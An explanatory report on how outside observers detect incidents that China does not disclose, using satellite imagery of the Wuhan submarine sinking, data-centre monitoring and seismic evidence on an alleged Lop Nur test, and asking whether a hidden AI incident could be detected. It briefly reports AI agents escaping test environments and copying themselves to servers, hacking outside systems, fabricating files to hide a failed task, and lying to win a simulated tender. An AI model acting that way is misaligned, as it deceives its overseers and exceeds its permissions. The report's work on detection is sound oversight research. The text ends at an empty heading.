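# How outside observers detect incidents that China does not disclose, and whether they could detect a hidden AI incident

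## What outsiders must find out, and what an AI incident leaves behind

Chinese authorities and companies have sometimes kept silent about industrial accidents, disease outbreaks and deaths, and outsiders later worked out what had happened from satellite photographs, saved social media posts, leaked files or mortality figures. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI). Chinese firms build some of the most capable AI models in the world, and developers use these models to power AI agents, which are programs that use a model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human intervention. An agent could escape its developer's control, or a model could do serious damage, and the developer and the government could both decide to say nothing.

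Nobody outside can say with confidence whether this has already happened. *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters investigation (Baptista and Chen, 2026), drew on more than 200 documents and a dozen interviews and found no Chinese-powered agent that had escaped to the wider internet on its own. Scott Singer, who helps lead research on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told Reuters that outsiders do not know whether China has had incidents like the recent American ones, and that any such incidents "might not be publicly reported".

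An *incident* is an event that caused serious harm or a serious loss of control, or came close to doing so. It is *undisclosed* when those responsible know of it and have not made it public. This definition excludes failures that the developer has missed, which are plausible. In one test that Baptista and Chen describe, agents fabricated files to hide their failure to finish a task.

An outsider who wants to expose an undisclosed incident has to notice that something happened, then establish what it was, then convince other people. Suppose a bakery opens at six every morning, and one Tuesday at eight a regular customer finds the shutters down. The closed shutters are a *trace*, meaning anything an incident leaves that someone outside the responsible body can observe. They stand out to the customer because she knows the bakery's usual hours, which are her *baseline*, the normal pattern against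 which an observer judges a change. A tourist who didn't know the hours would notice nothing unusual. The customer has made a *detection*, meaning she has noticed that something unusual happened, but she doesn't yet know what. If an oven caught fire at two that morning, the *detection lag*, the time between an incident and when an outsider first notices it, was six hours.

*Attribution* means establishing what happened and who was responsible, and it usually takes longer. The customer has to rule out a death in the family, then find out whether the baker or the electrician caused the fire. *Confirmation* is support from a second, independent source that is strong enough for others to rely on. An insurance assessor who inspected the oven could provide it. Two neighbours who both heard the story from the baker's cousin could not, because they count as one source.

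### How much a trace should count

A trace such as a closed bakery can also appear when nothing is wrong, for example during a holiday. How far it should move an observer depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the trace is if the incident happened than if it did not.

likelihood ratio = P(sign | incident) ÷ P(sign | no incident)

The expression P(sign | incident) stands for the probability of seeing the sign, given that the incident happened. The ratio then goes into a form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

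posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of an incident are the probability that it happened divided by the probability that it did not. The prior odds are the observer's odds before seeing the sign, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The formula comes from dividing Bayes' rule for "incident" by Bayes' rule for "no incident". The overall probability of the sign appears in both, so it cancels.

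A sign that is equally probable whether or not an incident happened has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence either way, however dramatic it looks. The ratio's denominator is the probability of seeing the sign when there has been no incident. Estimating it requires knowing what is normal at the site, so someone who has looked only once cannot reliably do it. The prior odds matter just as much. Serious incidents are presumably rare in any given week at any given firm, so even after a fairly telling sign, it can still be more likely that nothing happened. Anyone who watches hundreds of sites will see something odd at one of them most weeks.

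If two signs are independent both when the incident happened and when it did not, the observer can multiply their ratios, which is why independent confirmation strengthens the evidence so much. In the example of the two neighbours and the cousin, the reports are not independent, so the second has a ratio close to 1 and adds almost nothing.

A likelihood ratio can also be calculated for the absence of a sign. It is the probability of seeing no sign if the incident happened, divided by the probability of seeing no sign if it did not. If a large explosion would almost certainly register on instruments abroad, the lack of a reading is strong evidence that no such explosion took place. If an incident would rarely produce a sign that outsiders can see, the ratio is just below 1 and they learn very little from the absence of one. The Reuters search is much closer to this second situation. A firm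 that wanted to hide an escape would be unlikely to describe it in a research paper or technical report, so finding no escape in such documents should lower the odds of one only a little.

### Known cases are failed concealments

Nobody can estimate from the historical cases how often concealment works, because every case available for study is a concealment that failed. Outsiders know about the submarine that sank at a Wuhan shipyard in 2024 because commercial satellites photographed the site. The cases therefore exclude any accident that left nothing for anyone to photograph, overhear or copy.

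Outsiders observe only the number of known cases, which equals the number of incidents multiplied by the share that come to light. Ten known cases are equally consistent with ten incidents that all came to light and with a thousand incidents of which 1% did.

The same distortion affects detection lags. An incident from 2024 that will surface in 2040 is missing from today's records, so the average lag among known recent cases is too short. Known cases are also skewed towards accidents that were large, deadly, outdoors or close to many witnesses, and a hidden software failure has few of those features.

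Statisticians can partly get around this with a method borrowed from biologists who count fish in a lake. Suppose one method finds *a* incidents, a second finds *b*, and *m* of those incidents are found by both. If the methods work independently, the total is roughly *a* × *b* ÷ *m*. A small overlap implies that both methods missed many incidents. The independence assumption is doubtful for concealed accidents, because a disaster that kills hundreds of people near a city tends to be detected by every method. That inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so the result is better read as a minimum.

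The known cases show that a method has worked, what it needed, and how long it took that time. There is no such evidence for AI in China, so the evidence on methods has to come mostly from other kinds of accidents.

### What Chinese firms must report, and to whom

Chinese law requires firms to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the state, but gives them only narrow duties to inform anyone else. The reporting procedure comes from measures in force since 1 November 2025, although the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) traces the underlying duties to earlier laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), a press Q&A from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's top internet regulator, gives the deadlines: one hour for critical infrastructure, two for central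 government bodies and four for everyone else. Firms that cause serious harm by reporting late, falsely or not at all face heavier penalties, while a firm that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may be treated leniently. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the firm must also file a full account of causes, damage and liability, according to the English text in CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. None of the 14 articles in that text requires anyone to publish anything. Under other laws, a firm must tell users about a data security incident and tell individuals about a leak of their personal information, according to *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026) from JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. The firm may skip the notice to individuals if its countermeasures effectively averted the harm.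 The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, raised the maximum fine for firms to 10 million yuan in the most serious cases and added the law's first clause on AI, but that clause states principles and places no direct duty on companies.

The state may not hear of every incident either, because firms have to report only those graded "relatively major" or above. The minimum thresholds that JETRO lists include the following.

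| | Relatively major | Major | Especially major |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal data leaked | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Direct economic loss (yuan) | 5 million | 20 million | 100 million |
| Outage of an entire critical infrastructure system | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |

The remaining criteria concern partial outages, the theft or falsification of important data, and the spread of illegal content through hacked websites and platforms. No criterion mentions loss of control over a model. If an agent left its test environment and spent a week on the company's own servers without doing measurable damage, the incident would probably fall below every threshold, unless officials counted something the agent had touched as important data. In that case, the regulator could know no more about the incident than outside researchers do. Incidents that involve state secrets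 follow separate rules, which presumably cover much of the military's use of AI.

AI-specific documents address the problem more directly but have less legal force. In September 2025 TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued practical guidelines for emergencies in generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, including data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) listed preventing loss of control among its principles and included an appendix on agents. The framework is non-binding guidance. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law compared it to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company's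 conduct.

China's May 2026 guidelines on AI agents go further for sectors such as healthcare and public safety. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* mentions mandatory standards, government filings and product recalls for these sectors, along with a planned national platform that would give each agent a digital identity. The authorities would hold the filings and identity records, but a recall would be hard to hide from the hospitals using the product.

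Foreign governments may eventually have a direct channel for learning about AI incidents in China. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed to set up a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents after a summit in Washington in September 2026. It was still under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The channel would help only if Beijing knew of an incident and chose to report it, and officials in Washington could then keep the information secret.

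### Where the traces of an AI incident lie

An explosion leaves a crater and a sunken ship brings salvage cranes, but an AI failure may cause no physical damage. Most of its traces are records on computers, so the chance of detecting it depends heavily on whose computers they are. On that basis, there are four kinds of AI incident.

Some incidents stay inside the developer's own computers. An agent under test might find a password, copy itself to another server in the same company and run there until an engineer shuts it down. The evidence consists of logs and internal messages, which the firm controls, and the staff's memories. Outsiders would need a leak, a talkative employee or an unusually frank research paper. Baptista and Chen note that Chinese AI companies have not faced calls from whistleblowing employees as American ones have. Chinese officials take such events seriously. Wang Lihong,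 a deputy bureau director at the internet regulator, said on 1 September 2026 that test-environment escapes disclosed by major technology companies showed "extreme loss-of-control risks". She did not say whether the companies were American or Chinese.

Other incidents would spread beyond the developer to other systems in China, such as a cloud provider's other customers or a payment app. People with no reason to protect the developer would then hold some of the traces. Each affected operator has its own duty to report if the damage is large enough, and users complain online when a service stops working. But the victims answer to the same authorities as the developer. Outsiders would also struggle to identify the cause, because services often fail for ordinary reasons, and an outage caused by a runaway agent looks much like one caused by a faulty update.

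An incident that reaches systems abroad leaves evidence where no Chinese authority can delete it. Earlier in 2026, agents developed by the American company OpenAI escaped a laboratory and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source platform, and in September Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Like these victims, a foreign victim of a Chinese agent would have its own logs. But it might struggle to tell who was behind the intrusion, or whether a person or a program was giving the commands. Even if it identified the model, it might not know who was using it, because many Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. All the agents in the cases that Baptista and Chen collected ran on Chinese models, but not all had Chinese developers or operators. An incident that is contained at first becomes far easier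 to detect if it later reaches a server abroad.

Finally, the failure can be built into a product or model that others use. A developer might discover that a training run had left a model with a dangerous flaw, and release it anyway. Every copy would then carry a trace of the failure. Foreign laboratories can keep an open-weight model and test it for years, whereas a firm that runs a model only on its own servers can alter it overnight. Testing reveals how the model behaves, but not what the developer knew or whether anything went wrong inside the company. Baptista and Chen report an experiment in which agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot made false claims to win a simulated business tender. American models did much the same. Such behaviour is worrying, but it is too common to be much evidence that one particular firm is hiding an incident, so its likelihood ratio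 is close to 1.

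## Satellite images

Satellite observers had unusually good conditions at the Wuhan shipyard where the submarine sank in 2024. They would see much less evidence at a data centre where an AI model had got out of control.

### How outsiders found the sunken submarine

The Wuchang Shipyard, on the Yangtze just outside Wuhan, belongs to the state-owned China State Shipbuilding Corporation. *Neither Fish Nor Fowl* (Kirchberger and Carlson, 2025) reports that an image from 26 April 2024 shows an unfamiliar submarine with an X-shaped stern at the yard. On 29 May a submarine lay in the berth where the yard usually fits out new boats, and nothing looked wrong. Two weeks later four crane barges had gathered around that berth and the submarine was no longer visible. Images from the company Planet Labs show the barges there from at least 12 to 17 June, along with a floating boom of the kind used to contain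 oil spills. The barges were gone by the first week of July.

Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer at the think tank Center for a New American Security, was the first to notice, after the shadow of one of the cranes caught his attention. He compared an image from 13 June with the one from May and described the difference in a series of posts on X in July. The War Zone's *Odd Activity At Chinese Submarine Shipyard Draws Interest* (2024) added that the space between the cranes was roughly the length of a Yuan-class boat, the diesel-electric type that the yard mostly builds. The article did not rule out a mundane explanation.

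On 16 July Shugart posted a sharper image, taken on 5 July, of a submarine at a different pier. He could not tell whether it was the same one, according to The Maritime Executive's *China’s Newest Nuclear Sub Sank at Dock Undergoing Outfitting* (2024). It could have been a different one, because the yard had also launched an export submarine in late April, according to Naval News' *Reviewing The Chinese Navy In 2025*.

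On 26 September the Wall Street Journal reported, citing US officials, that the submarine had sunk and was nuclear-powered. *New Chinese nuclear attack submarine sank during construction, US official says* (Copp, 2024) cites a senior defence official who put the sinking between May and June. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was "not familiar with the situation". Space War reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson in Beijing gave much the same answer the next day.

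If the boat in the 29 May image is the one that sank, it sank between then and 12 June. Public detection therefore took about five to seven weeks, counting to mid-July, when Shugart was posting. US officials confirmed the sinking about ten weeks later. American intelligence agencies may have known much earlier, but the officials did not say when they found out.

That confirmation is weaker than it sounds, because the official Copp quoted pointed to satellite images of the cranes, which Shugart had already used. But the officials also named the submarine's class and type of propulsion, which they could not have learned from commercial photographs, so they presumably had other sources. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that the story embarrassed China, which gave Washington a motive to release it. He also thought releasing a false story would be risky, since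 leaks only work if journalists believe them. Chinese internet users called the story bogus, and Roggeveen wondered whether a submarine could sink in such shallow water. It could certainly flood and settle on the bottom, and four cranes would be a sensible way to raise it. A sinking is by far the most likely explanation, though Kirchberger and Carlson still considered it an open question in January 2025.

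### Why it worked, and what the images left open

Shugart knew where to look because naval analysts already watched the yard. The submarine was large and lay in the open, and its owner could not raise it without bringing in equipment that was also large and in the open. A layman would have seen nothing unusual about barges at a shipyard, but Shugart knew from earlier images what that berth normally looked like. He could therefore judge one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio, which is how rarely four cranes would gather around a fitting-out berth if nothing had gone wrong.

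The timing of the images mattered just as much. An analyst with only the images from 29 May and 5 July would have seen a submarine at one pier and then a submarine at another, with no sign of an accident.

The photographs were far less useful for establishing what had sunk. *China's Newest Nuclear Submarine Sank, Setting Back Its Military Modernization* (Gordon, 2024) reports that Shugart did not know at first that the boat was nuclear-powered. Several specialists doubted the officials' description. China had built all its nuclear-powered attack and ballistic missile submarines at another yard, in Huludao. Kirchberger and Carlson pointed out that the boat was too small for a nuclear attack submarine and about the size of a Yuan. Its reported type number, 041, also continued the series for conventional boats, while nuclear boats have numbers beginning with 09.

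As a compromise, Kirchberger and Carlson hypothesized that the boat might have a small auxiliary reactor, a "nuclear battery", in place of the Stirling engine that lets Yuan-class submarines run underwater without air. This would explain both the officials' wording and the small hull. University of Navarra's *What to make of China's most advanced submarine to date* calls the boat conventionally powered. Naval News found no further verified information in 2025, but its June 2026 article *New Mystery Submarine Signals China's Rapid Undersea Expansion* presents the auxiliary reactor as fact. Satellite images show the length of a hull and the shape of its stern, which are not enough to establish whether there is a reactor inside.

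US officials told the Journal that they did not know whether anyone had died and had seen no sign of Chinese officials testing the water for radiation. According to Lawfare, a US national security publication, US officials also did not know whether there was nuclear fuel on board, although outside experts thought it likely.

### Resolution, revisit time, cloud and cover

*Resolution* is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at ten metres per pixel, enough to show land clearing or a new building. Identifying equipment takes much finer images. A cooling fan 5.5 metres across is about half as wide as a Sentinel-2 pixel, but at 30 centimetres per pixel it is 18 pixels wide, and an analyst can count such fans. The sharpest commercial satellites resolve objects the size of a cutting board, according to Scientific American's *War is getting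 harder to hide from space*. Vantor operates ten of them and can photograph a high-priority spot up to 15 times a day. Another company, Planet, has hundreds of satellites and covers far more ground.

Whether a satellite photographs a short event depends partly on its *revisit time*, the interval between passes over a site. The Wuchang cranes were in place for at least six days. A satellite that passed daily would have had six chances to photograph them. If cloud spoiled seven passes in ten, the probability of at least one clear image would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. A satellite that passed every 16 days would have a 6 in 16 chance of passing during those six days, and about an 11% chance of getting a clear image. The 88% figure is somewhat too high, because cloudy days come in runs.

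Ordinary satellite cameras cannot photograph through roofs, so if the submarine had sunk inside a covered dock, there might have been nothing to capture. A recent high-resolution image also costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so private analysts buy images of places they already suspect. Analysts who used images to follow digging at the Lop Nur nuclear test site and to count cars outside Wuhan hospitals knew beforehand where to look.

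### What images show of a data centre

A large AI data centre is hard to hide once someone knows roughly where it is. Its chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends onto the roof or the surrounding ground, where it appears as rows of boxes with fans on top. Lines of diesel generators for backup power stand beside the building, with an electrical substation nearby. Chinese operators often put the substation inside a building of its own, but the cables still reveal it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, explains in its *Methodology* how it uses this combination of features to tell data centres from warehouses and factories. On 3 December 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

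Epoch can estimate capacity from the cooling equipment because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit and measure it or count its fans. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, converts those features into cooling capacity. Then they calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

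where IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses, and the overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The next step gives the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × 1.14)

The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment other than the AI servers.

One building at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Epoch uses a model to estimate their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure implied by a permit document. Assuming an overhead of 1.1 for illustration, the IT power would be about 191 MW. If the building held only Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip that needs about 1.28 kilowatts of server power, it could run roughly 130,000 of them. Google largely uses its own chips, so Epoch states capacity in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would match the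 performance of the installed chips.

Epoch's analysis suggests that the resulting estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The method does not work on some Amazon data centres because they have no obvious external fans.

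Satellite images are useful for exposing false claims about construction. The Emirati company Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of a new data centre in Ajman were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists found the steelwork only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something different by "steel structures".

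Working out who uses a data centre is harder. A site at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 221 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, only as the possible owner and user of the chips. If something odd happened there, an analyst would not know for certain which company to ask.

### Would an emergency shutdown be visible?

Nobody seems to have published a test of this, so the answer has to be inferred from what the sensors can record. Ordinary images show some signs that a data centre is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry on a 170 MW site near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, relies on parked cars, water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured smears on the fans. The smears appear because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, and the spinning blades move in between. If the fans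 stopped, the smears and vapour should disappear.

But someone would have to take a picture at the right time. Two consecutive entries in Epoch's timeline for Horinger are from 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026, almost nine months apart. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026), an entry on an Alibaba site in Hebei, was updated in July 2026, but its newest image was from December 2025. This schedule suits Epoch's purpose, which is to follow construction, but a three-day shutdown could easily fall between two images. The Federation of American Scientists also judged ordinary images better for tracking construction than for tracking continuing activity, and noted that they do not reveal fan speed.

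Thermal images, which record heat, are more promising. The British company SatVu sells them at 3.5 metres per pixel. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the company's claim that one image showed which parts of a cryptocurrency mine were running. SatVu released that image in January 2026 but must have taken it in 2023, because its first satellite worked only from June to December of that year, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, and its second did not launch until March 2026. SatVu says a future fleet could make up to 20 passes a day.

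In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", which is wrong for thermal infrared. Clouds absorb the radiation from the ground, so the satellite measures the temperature of the cloud top, according to *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* (2026). Images from the American Landsat programme are public, but they record heat at 100 metres per pixel every 16 days (*HeatMat*, 2026). These images might show a whole campus going cold for a month.

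Even with frequent, clear thermal images, an analyst would still have to distinguish an emergency from more ordinary events. The patterns below are inferred from how data centres work.

| Event | Cooling equipment | Backup generators | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers stop one model | Little change, or a dip until the chips get other work | Off | Normal |
| Engineers cut power to a whole building | Fans stop and equipment cools | Off | Normal |
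| Planned maintenance | Usually one section cools at a time | Off, apart from tests | Normal, perhaps with service vehicles |
| Power cut | Keeps running on backup power | Hot | Neighbours may lose power too |

A power cut should be the easiest to recognise, because the backup generators start. An emergency shutdown of a whole building would look much like a cooling fault, a fire alarm or a pause to replace chips. These are all presumably far more common than an AI model getting out of control.

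The first row is the biggest problem for outside observers because it is probably what would happen. Engineers who found an agent copying itself between servers would end its processes, cancel its passwords and perhaps disconnect part of the network. They would have little reason to switch off the building, since that would stop everyone else's work too. With the servers still on, heat would dip only until the chips were given another job, which would happen soon at a busy firm. Training runs cause the same dip when they end or crash. A dip is therefore weak evidence of an incident, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1, and a normal-looking image does almost nothing to rule one out.

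Instruments closer to a site can detect more than satellites. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* describes how reporters flew a thermal drone near an xAI power plant in Mississippi in January 2026 and recorded gas turbines running without a permit. Foreign reporters would probably be stopped if they tried this in Inner Mongolia, and thermal images of computers are much harder to interpret than those of turbines.

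### Finding a secret data centre

All this assumes that the analyst knows the data centre exists. Research on how to police a future AI treaty has examined how to find unknown data centres, and most of the answers depend on size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A 10 MW site needs large cooling towers or chillers but fits into about 2,000 square metres. This combination is unusual. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. At 1 MW, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 kW, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container.

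Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on one open study, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Recognising data centres in a sample is easier than searching a country for them. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 10,000, a search of a million industrial buildings would produce 100 false alarms, perhaps for one real site. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find even very large data centres from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. Its view seems to fit a search of China better than Clymer's result does, at least when outsiders have no tip about where to start.

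Deliberate concealment makes the search even harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to hide. They use chip sales to set a rough upper limit on hidden capacity. Analysts have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner and could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. An operator could also build a data center underwater, though the difficulty of maintaining it may be the strongest deterrent. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that satellites would be unlikely to detect the heat except in very shallow or calm water. It recommends watching the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables.

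A developer could also split a training run among hundreds of small sites, none of which would stand out in satellite images. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) proposes using electricity records to find such sites. Sixteen H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock. This is about 20 times the average use of an American household, and unlike the use of most businesses, it does not fall sharply at night. In British Columbia, the power company BC Hydro used a similar approach to locate cannabis growers who were stealing power at sites of roughly this size. It compared the electricity entering parts of its network with the amount its meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall's method needs similar data from inside the grid, which Chinese authorities could obtain but foreign researchers could not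 without Beijing's cooperation.

If an analyst happened to find an unlisted 30 MW building in Inner Mongolia, she could estimate how many chips it held, date its construction and perhaps tell whether it was running. That would be good evidence that someone had computing capacity they did not want to publicize. But the building would look the same from above whether its models were translating product listings or copying themselves onto servers they were not supposed to access.

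## Seismic sensors and government intelligence

An underground explosion shakes rock hundreds of kilometres away, so seismometers in another country can record a blast that satellites cannot photograph. When neither satellites nor seismometers can detect an incident, outsiders depend on spies and intercepted messages, and on a government willing to share what it learns. A recent accusation against China seems to rest on both seismic data and intelligence. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had held a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China has signed the treaty that bans such tests, but neither country has ratified it. Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and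 said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

### How seismologists tell an explosion from an earthquake

An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction. This mainly produces compressional waves, which move the rock back and forth along their direction of travel. In most earthquakes, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces much stronger shear waves than an explosion does. Shear waves move the rock from side to side. Compressional waves that are unusually strong relative to the shear waves therefore point to an explosion. Seismologists also estimate the depth, because an event ten kilometres down is too deep to be a test, and compare the recording with those of earlier earthquakes and tests in the same area.

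In February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event occurred close to Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site in Xinjiang. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that its waves looked more like those of past earthquakes than those of past tests. The researchers had many tests to compare it with, since China held ten documented tests at the site between 1990 and 1996, with magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5, according to RCTWG (2026), a Californian earthquake and tsunami education group.

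The event in June 2020 had a magnitude of only 2.75. Each whole step on the magnitude scale is a tenfold change in ground motion, so its waves were about 140 times smaller than those of the weakest of the ten tests. Only the nearest stations can record waves that small above the background noise. Having so few stations makes the comparison of waves much less reliable, because an earthquake sends strong shear waves in some directions and weak ones in others. These differences average out across many stations, but a single station may lie in a direction where the shear waves are weak and the earthquake looks like an explosion.

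### How a cavity muffles a test

Testers normally pack a nuclear device tightly into rock, which then absorbs the full shock. *Decoupling* means firing it in the middle of a large underground cavity, where much of the energy goes into raising the gas pressure and the walls receive a gentler push. The *yield*, the energy of the explosion measured in tonnes of TNT, then looks smaller from a distance:

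apparent yield = actual yield ÷ decoupling factor

Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said the 2020 signal would correspond to a nuclear explosion of about 10 tonnes if the device had been packed into hard rock. The yield would be larger if China had set it off in a cavity. The factors below for salt and rock come from a US National Academies report that Liang cites, and the factor for tunnels comes from *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026).

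| Setting | Decoupling factor | Actual yield behind an apparent 10 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Packed into rock | 1 | 10 tonnes |
| Long, tunnel-like chamber (conventional explosives) | about 5–10 | 50–100 tonnes |
| Cavity in rock | 20–40 | 200–400 tonnes |
| Cavity in salt | up to 70 | up to 700 tonnes |

Specialists disagree about which row fits Lop Nur. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez's study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls the site suitable for decoupling because it is built into a salt lake. But Liang notes that China's past tests there took place in granite and other rock, which makes it doubtful that the salt figure applies.

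Decoupling is also difficult. Kitov estimates that hiding a test of about 1,000 tonnes would take a cavity with a radius of some 20 metres, so the tester would have to remove and dispose of about 33,500 cubic metres of rock. In the podcast episode *Conscious Decoupling*, Lewis and Stein argue that a tester would practically have to reuse the cavity left by an earlier nuclear test, because observers would see a new one being dug. Radioactive gas can also seep to the surface through cracks in hard rock.

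Hardly anyone has measured how well the method works, which is one reason experts can disagree so widely. The US government was still collecting data on 30 September 2026, when it set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). The setup imitated a decoupled test in a tunnel, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026).

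### What the public evidence shows

Yeaw published the seismic details on 17 February 2026, eleven days after the accusation. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded the event at 09:18 GMT, and he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to Brumfiel's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

The station belongs to the worldwide monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). On 6 February, the organisation said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day in question. On 17 February, CTBTO (2026) reported "two very small seismic events" that day, 12 seconds apart. The organisation could not assess their cause with confidence because they were far below the size of test that the network can currently identify, about 500 tonnes or more. The two statements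 are compatible, but Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the organisation did not mention the events in the first.

The Norwegian foundation NORSAR, which specialises in detecting nuclear tests, found the signal independently. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as they would be in an explosion. But NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look the same when the data come mainly from one good station, and said it could neither confirm nor refute a test. It estimated a yield of 3 to 15 tonnes if the event was an explosion that was not set off in a cavity, so Yeaw's estimate of 10 tonnes is reasonable, and the dispute is about what caused the signal.

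Several reports have misstated the location. UNN's *US reveals new details of China's secret nuclear test* places the explosion 450 miles (720 km) from Lop Nur, which is roughly the distance between Lop Nur and the station in Kazakhstan. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German think tank SWP, makes the opposite mistake and puts the event directly beneath the test site. Osugi points out that the coordinates CTBTO published are more than 100 km from the site. Those coordinates are approximate, because NORSAR could not pin down the location from one station's data. The event may have happened at the test site, but the public data do not show that it did.

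SWP also suggests that the second event was the cavity collapsing after the blast. A collapse would happen in the same place as the explosion, but CTBTO's two sets of coordinates are about 59 kilometres apart. The gap may also be an error in the coordinates, in which case the data are too imprecise to support the collapse explanation. Yeaw himself spoke of "a singular explosion".

Small tremors appear to be common in this part of China. Kitov searched the monitoring network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020, covering roughly 580,000 square kilometres around Lop Nur. He used a computer to look for weaker signals with the same shape as recordings of known events. The search found 30 events in three days, only one of which was in CTBTO's official bulletin. An analyst would still have to check the other 29. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00 GMT, which Kitov takes as a hint that most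 came from open-pit mining and other industry. The alleged test, at 09:18, fell within those hours.

As a rough estimate, ten events a day spread evenly over the area would give about a 40% chance of at least one within 100 kilometres of the test site on any given day. The true chance is probably lower, because Kitov's events cluster in places with known mines or earthquakes. Still, a small tremor in the region around Lop Nur is not unusual in itself. Yeaw said the data did not fit a mining blast or an earthquake, but he did not persuade NORSAR that the data ruled out an earthquake.

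Other public evidence adds little. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They called the result inconclusive, since a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site or left nothing visible from above. They also searched earthquake databases and found only a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 kilometres away, more than an hour after the alleged test. Radioactive particles would be direct evidence of a nuclear explosion, but nobody has announced finding any. On-site inspections could settle the matter, but the treaty provides for them only once it enters into force.

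The public evidence should make a test seem somewhat more likely, but it is far from enough to show that one took place.

### What the secret evidence might add

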